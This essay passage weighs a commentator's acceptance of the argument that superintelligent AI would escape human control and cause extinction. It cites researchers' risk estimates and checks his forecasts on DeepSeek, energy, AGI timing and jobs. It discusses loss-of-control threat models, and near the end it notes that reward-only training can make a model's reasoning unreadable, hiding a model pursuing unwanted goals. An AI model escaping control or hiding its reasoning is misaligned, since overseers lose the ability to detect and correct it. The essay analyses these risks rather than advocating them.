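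Nielsen's view matters to Wong's claim because it makes refuting the doom argument less reassuring. Even if someone showed that training reliably instils the intended goals, the danger Nielsen describes would remain. His view also complicates a popular alternative to the doom argument. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, holds that AI is roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way physics and biology are, though perhaps more so, but physics produced the hydrogen bomb.

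Nielsen goes further and argues that alignment research has probably increased the risk. His example is training models on human ratings of their answers, which made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hit and helped start an AI race. He concedes that control over superintelligence may be useful, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong. The race is real, but if rogue AI is also a danger, somebody has to do alignment research at some point.

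### An unrefuted argument and a sound one

None of these replies shows that the doom argument is false. In that sense Wong has a point, but detailed replies existed well before he wrote. One was Quintin Pope's 2023 *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, which begins with the complaint that optimists seldom engage with the pessimists' specific arguments. It gives the economist Robin Hanson's explanation that small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop their own vocabulary, which outsiders don't bother to learn, so they object only in general terms.

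If Hanson is right, someone in Wong's position would hear few good replies whether or not the argument was correct, so the fact that Wong has not heard one is weak evidence that it is correct.

The same inference can lead to the opposite conclusion. A commenter on *james oofou's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, has found cogent overviews of AI safety and articles that predict near-certain doom, but nothing that is both, and concludes that there are no good reasons to believe in doom. Wong and this commenter differ mainly over who has the burden of proof. Anyone who claims that everybody will die ought to prove it, but a company that proposes to build superintelligence ought to show that it is safe, and an unrefuted argument for doom is a serious problem for showing that.

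To call the argument sound, we would need good reason to accept all of its premises together. If we leave aside whether developers will succeed, and give each of the other four steps a 90 per cent chance assuming the steps before it hold, the chance of doom by this route is about 66 per cent. At 80 per cent a step it is 41 per cent, and at 70 per cent it is 24 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, each step would need a chance of almost 99 per cent. Yudkowsky has warned against this kind of calculation, because people who split a claim into many stages tend to give each stage too low a number. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't show that each step here deserves 99 per cent. A person can find every premise more likely than not, know of no refutation of any of them, and still think humanity will probably survive.

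Many people inside the AI companies seem to hold roughly this view. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* under the name evhub, supported him. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence.

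His figure is a minimum and covers only ten years, so he could be much more pessimistic about what happens if superintelligence arrives. But if he expects it to arrive within those ten years, a figure near 10 per cent means he doubts at least one step of the argument.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board that same week, comes closer to Yudkowsky. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. He accepts most of the argument on that condition, but he concludes that most people "could die", which is much weaker than the book's title.

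## His forecasts about DeepSeek, energy, AGI and work

Some of Wong's statements about the AI industry are specific enough to check against events, which is hard to do with his views on extinction. The earliest is about DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released its R1 model on 20 January 2025.

### DeepSeek's "Google moment"

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working before it answers. This helps most with maths and code. R1 did about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, at a small fraction of the price. It was also open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, fell 16.9 per cent. The company lost about $600 billion in value, still the record a year later, according to Siegler (2026) in *DeepSought*.

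Investors had assumed that only a handful of very rich companies could build leading models, as Hetzner (2025) explained in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*. Then they saw a training cost of $5.576 million in DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model underneath R1. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, pointed out that DeepSeek had multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours of V3's training run by a rental price of $2 an hour, leaving out all earlier research and experiments. Stratechery still found the figure plausible, partly because V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each fragment of text.

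DeepSeek's method of training the model to reason was also simple. It gave its V3 model questions in maths, code and logic, let it try several answers to each, and rewarded it for correct answers and for setting out its thinking in the right format. R1-Zero, a trial version that learned only in this way, improved its score on a well-known maths competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Wong thought it was more like a "Google moment". When Google prepared to sell shares in 2004, much of the industry realised that it ran its search engine on huge clusters of cheap computers, while its rivals were buying expensive servers. Google also published papers on how the clusters worked, and other engineers copied them, whereas the Soviets did not publish plans for their rocket. In Wong's account, DeepSeek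 was even more open than Google because it published its method along with the model.

Others drew the same contrast that week. Stratechery's *The World Discovers DeepSeek* compared R1 to a Sputnik whose makers had "explained in great detail how they got there". Andreessen's own firm, a16z, conceded in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* that R1 was "not exactly Sputnik". A competitor mainly needs to know whether it can copy the achievement, and Wong's comparison is clearly better on this point, though imperfect because DeepSeek did not release its training data.

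Andreessen's comparison of R1 to Sputnik is defensible if we take it more literally. Siegler notes that the United States was already close to reaching space in 1957, and that Sputnik mainly spurred it on. R1 had a similar effect on Altman, who praised it and promised to "pull up some releases".

The Google comparison is also flawed because Google stayed far ahead of the companies that copied it. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American chart that January, but Siegler found it outside the top 500 a year later. By then, Google's Demis Hassabis estimated that the best Chinese work was about six months behind the best American work. However, China did gain a lead in open models.

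### Whether American companies caught up

Wong predicted that an American company would match DeepSeek's savings within three to six months, or by late July 2025. American companies don't usually publish their training costs, so the best public measure is the price they charged customers. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of text) of output from R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1.

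OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January at $4.40, still twice DeepSeek's price. In April xAI began selling Grok 3 mini, which was at least comparable to R1 on common maths and coding tests, for 50 cents. Judged by price, the prediction came true slightly early. A company can sell below cost, so xAI's own costs may not have fallen as far. But when DeepSeek released an improved R1 at the end of May, there was no second panic. Mowshowitz argues in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* that the first release had made DeepSeek look less far behind than it was, because the company had shipped R1 as soon as it could.

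Wong was less clearly right about the reason. He expected the Americans to catch up by copying what DeepSeek had published, but OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, a month before R1 came out. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that neither V3 nor R1 was very surprising given how costs had been falling, as Mowshowitz reports in *DeepSeek Don't Panic*. Hassabis likewise called DeepSeek "not an outlier on the efficiency curve" (quoted in Malik 2025). Both men were competitors of DeepSeek and had an obvious interest in saying so. But Malik also quotes Altman's estimate that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If that is roughly right, someone would probably have matched R1 before long even if DeepSeek had not explained its methods.

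OpenAI, in turn, accused DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Stratechery said it would be odd if DeepSeek had not done this, since so many companies did.

The Americans also did not close the gap for good. When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, the programmer Simon Willison described it as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price".

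### Energy

In the autumn of 2025, Microsoft was worried about a shortage of electricity. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast with Altman that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as TechRadar reported in *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*. He lacked "warm shells", buildings that already have power and cooling. That November, Wong forecast that more efficient software would ease the shortage sooner than new power plants would.

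The timing is in his favour, because a company can install better software across its data centres within weeks, while a power plant takes years to build. American labs also had a lot of waste to remove. Stratechery observed that they had spent little effort on optimisation because buying more Nvidia chips was easier.

The forecast could mean that each megawatt will do more useful work, or that companies will stop running short of megawatts. The first of these is happening. A Microsoft energy executive told The Edge Singapore that the work a 100-megawatt data centre can do changes whenever the company installs new servers. This gain comes from hardware, so it supports Wong only in part. By September 2026, Microsoft's engineers were also describing in *The yield imperative* how they redesign memory, networking and power together to get more out of what they have.

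Greater efficiency ends an electricity shortage only if demand grows more slowly than efficiency does. If new software halves the electricity each answer needs, and people then ask for three times as many answers, consumption rises by half. Nadella predicted something like this on the day Nvidia's shares fell, writing that AI's use would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. He called this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that better steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

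Nadella sells computing and had every reason to calm investors that day, but the following months supported what he said. Nvidia recovered and became the first company worth $5 trillion. Less than a year after R1, Nadella was short of electricity, despite the large and well-publicised gain in efficiency.

American data centres used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, over 4 per cent of the country's electricity. TechSpot's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella says power, not chips, is now the biggest barrier* cites an expectation that this will more than double by 2030, which implies growth of 12 per cent a year or more. A proper verdict must wait until 2026 ends and full figures are available. For now, Wong seems to be right that software is the quicker remedy, but he was probably wrong if he meant that it would be enough.

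### AGI in 2027

In January 2026 Wong wrote that AGI in American labs was "on track to emerge in 2027". It is too early to judge this forecast. It will be hard to judge even in 2027, because he did not define AGI and because "on track" could have been accurate when he wrote it even if AGI arrives late.

A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a more careful version. The reader quotes someone who defines AGI as AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and puts the chance of it by 2027 at 25 per cent. The reader then offers a bet in which the forecaster loses $1,000 or wins $3,000, which is fair at 25 per cent. The terms are weaker than the odds, because the reader thinks that employment in such jobs should be collapsing by the end of 2027 if the forecast is right, but AI could be able to do a job for some time before employers reorganised to use it.

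The best recent evidence for Wong comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If AGI was due in early 2029 at the old pace, it would arrive around the end of 2027 at the new one. But well-specified tasks are the ones AI does best, and much intellectual work is working out what the task is. Outsiders also can't check the estimate well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

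By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), gives a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction. The gap of two decades exists partly because the forecasts are about different milestones. Respondents forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas AGI in its usual sense only has to match humans at nearly all intellectual work, which an AI might well do years earlier. However, the respondents were told to assume that their milestone comes this century, which makes their dates earlier than they would otherwise be.

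The institute also polled its panel in April and May, several months before METR published. Even so, the definitions would have to differ greatly to explain a twenty-year gap, and most of the panel would probably think Wong's date is too early. METR's finding makes 2027 worth taking seriously, but it does not justify expecting AGI by then with any confidence.

### Work

Wong has said little about what AI will do to jobs. In 2023 he told Royle that he advised technology workers to move into AI because of the "enormous amount of leverage that an individual can have". This was sensible advice at the time, but the leverage depends on AI needing a person to direct it, and AGI in the usual sense could do most of the directing itself. AI's effect on employment has been modest so far. Employers cited it in about 55,000 of the 1.1 million job cuts they announced in the United States in 2025, according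 to Tom's Guide's *AI will 'result in the great disemboweling of white-collar jobs'* (2026). The World Economic Forum's latest projection, which AIAIAI.FYI's *Jobs & economy* summarises, is for 89 million net new jobs worldwide by 2032, with AI adding only 400,000 of them. That projection is hard to reconcile with Wong's date for AGI, unless employers are extremely slow to use AGI.

### Open publication and the doom argument

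In his DeepSeek thread, Wong treats publication as a reason for calm, since a rival that explains its methods has not left anyone behind. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, making the similar point that the moats closed-source companies build are "temporary". Although this is comforting for anyone worried about market share, it ought to alarm someone who accepts the doom argument, as Wong does, because a cheap published method lets more people try to build superintelligence.

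Wong touches on this at the end of the thread, where he remarks that the only real consequence is to bring AI utopia or doom closer. We can't tell from this one-sentence aside whether he would rather DeepSeek had kept its method secret.

The two positions are compatible if the thread only describes the effects of publication and does not recommend it. A more interesting defence is that someone who feared superintelligence had good reason to tell everybody that they had not been beaten, because calling R1 a Sputnik moment amounts to calling for a race. People did call for one. Andreessen's firm hoped that R1 would "light a fire" under government and business, and was pleased that President Trump had revoked his predecessor's orders on AI. Amodei wanted America to race towards AGI.

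In *DeepSeek Lemon It's Wednesday*, Mowshowitz took Altman's promise of earlier releases to mean that OpenAI would go faster and take fewer precautions.

If Amodei is right that R1 was roughly on trend, rivals would have found similar savings within months, so this one publication probably did little harm. The habit of publishing is a bigger worry, and Lawfare notes that detailed papers had become rarer among the leading American companies. DeepSeek also released more than Google had. Google's imitators had to write their own software, while DeepSeek gave away a finished model that it can't recall.

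The method itself has a safety drawback. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers in the right format, and the model's reasoning came out in a mixture of languages that people found hard to follow. DeepSeek corrected this in R1 by adding examples of readable reasoning. A company that copied only the cheap reward-based training would lose one of the few ways to notice that a model is pursuing something it shouldn't.

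Someone with Wong's fears could still favour openness, because researchers outside the companies can examine an open-weight model and might learn how to align it. But that research would take time, and Wong forecasts that AGI may be only about a year away.
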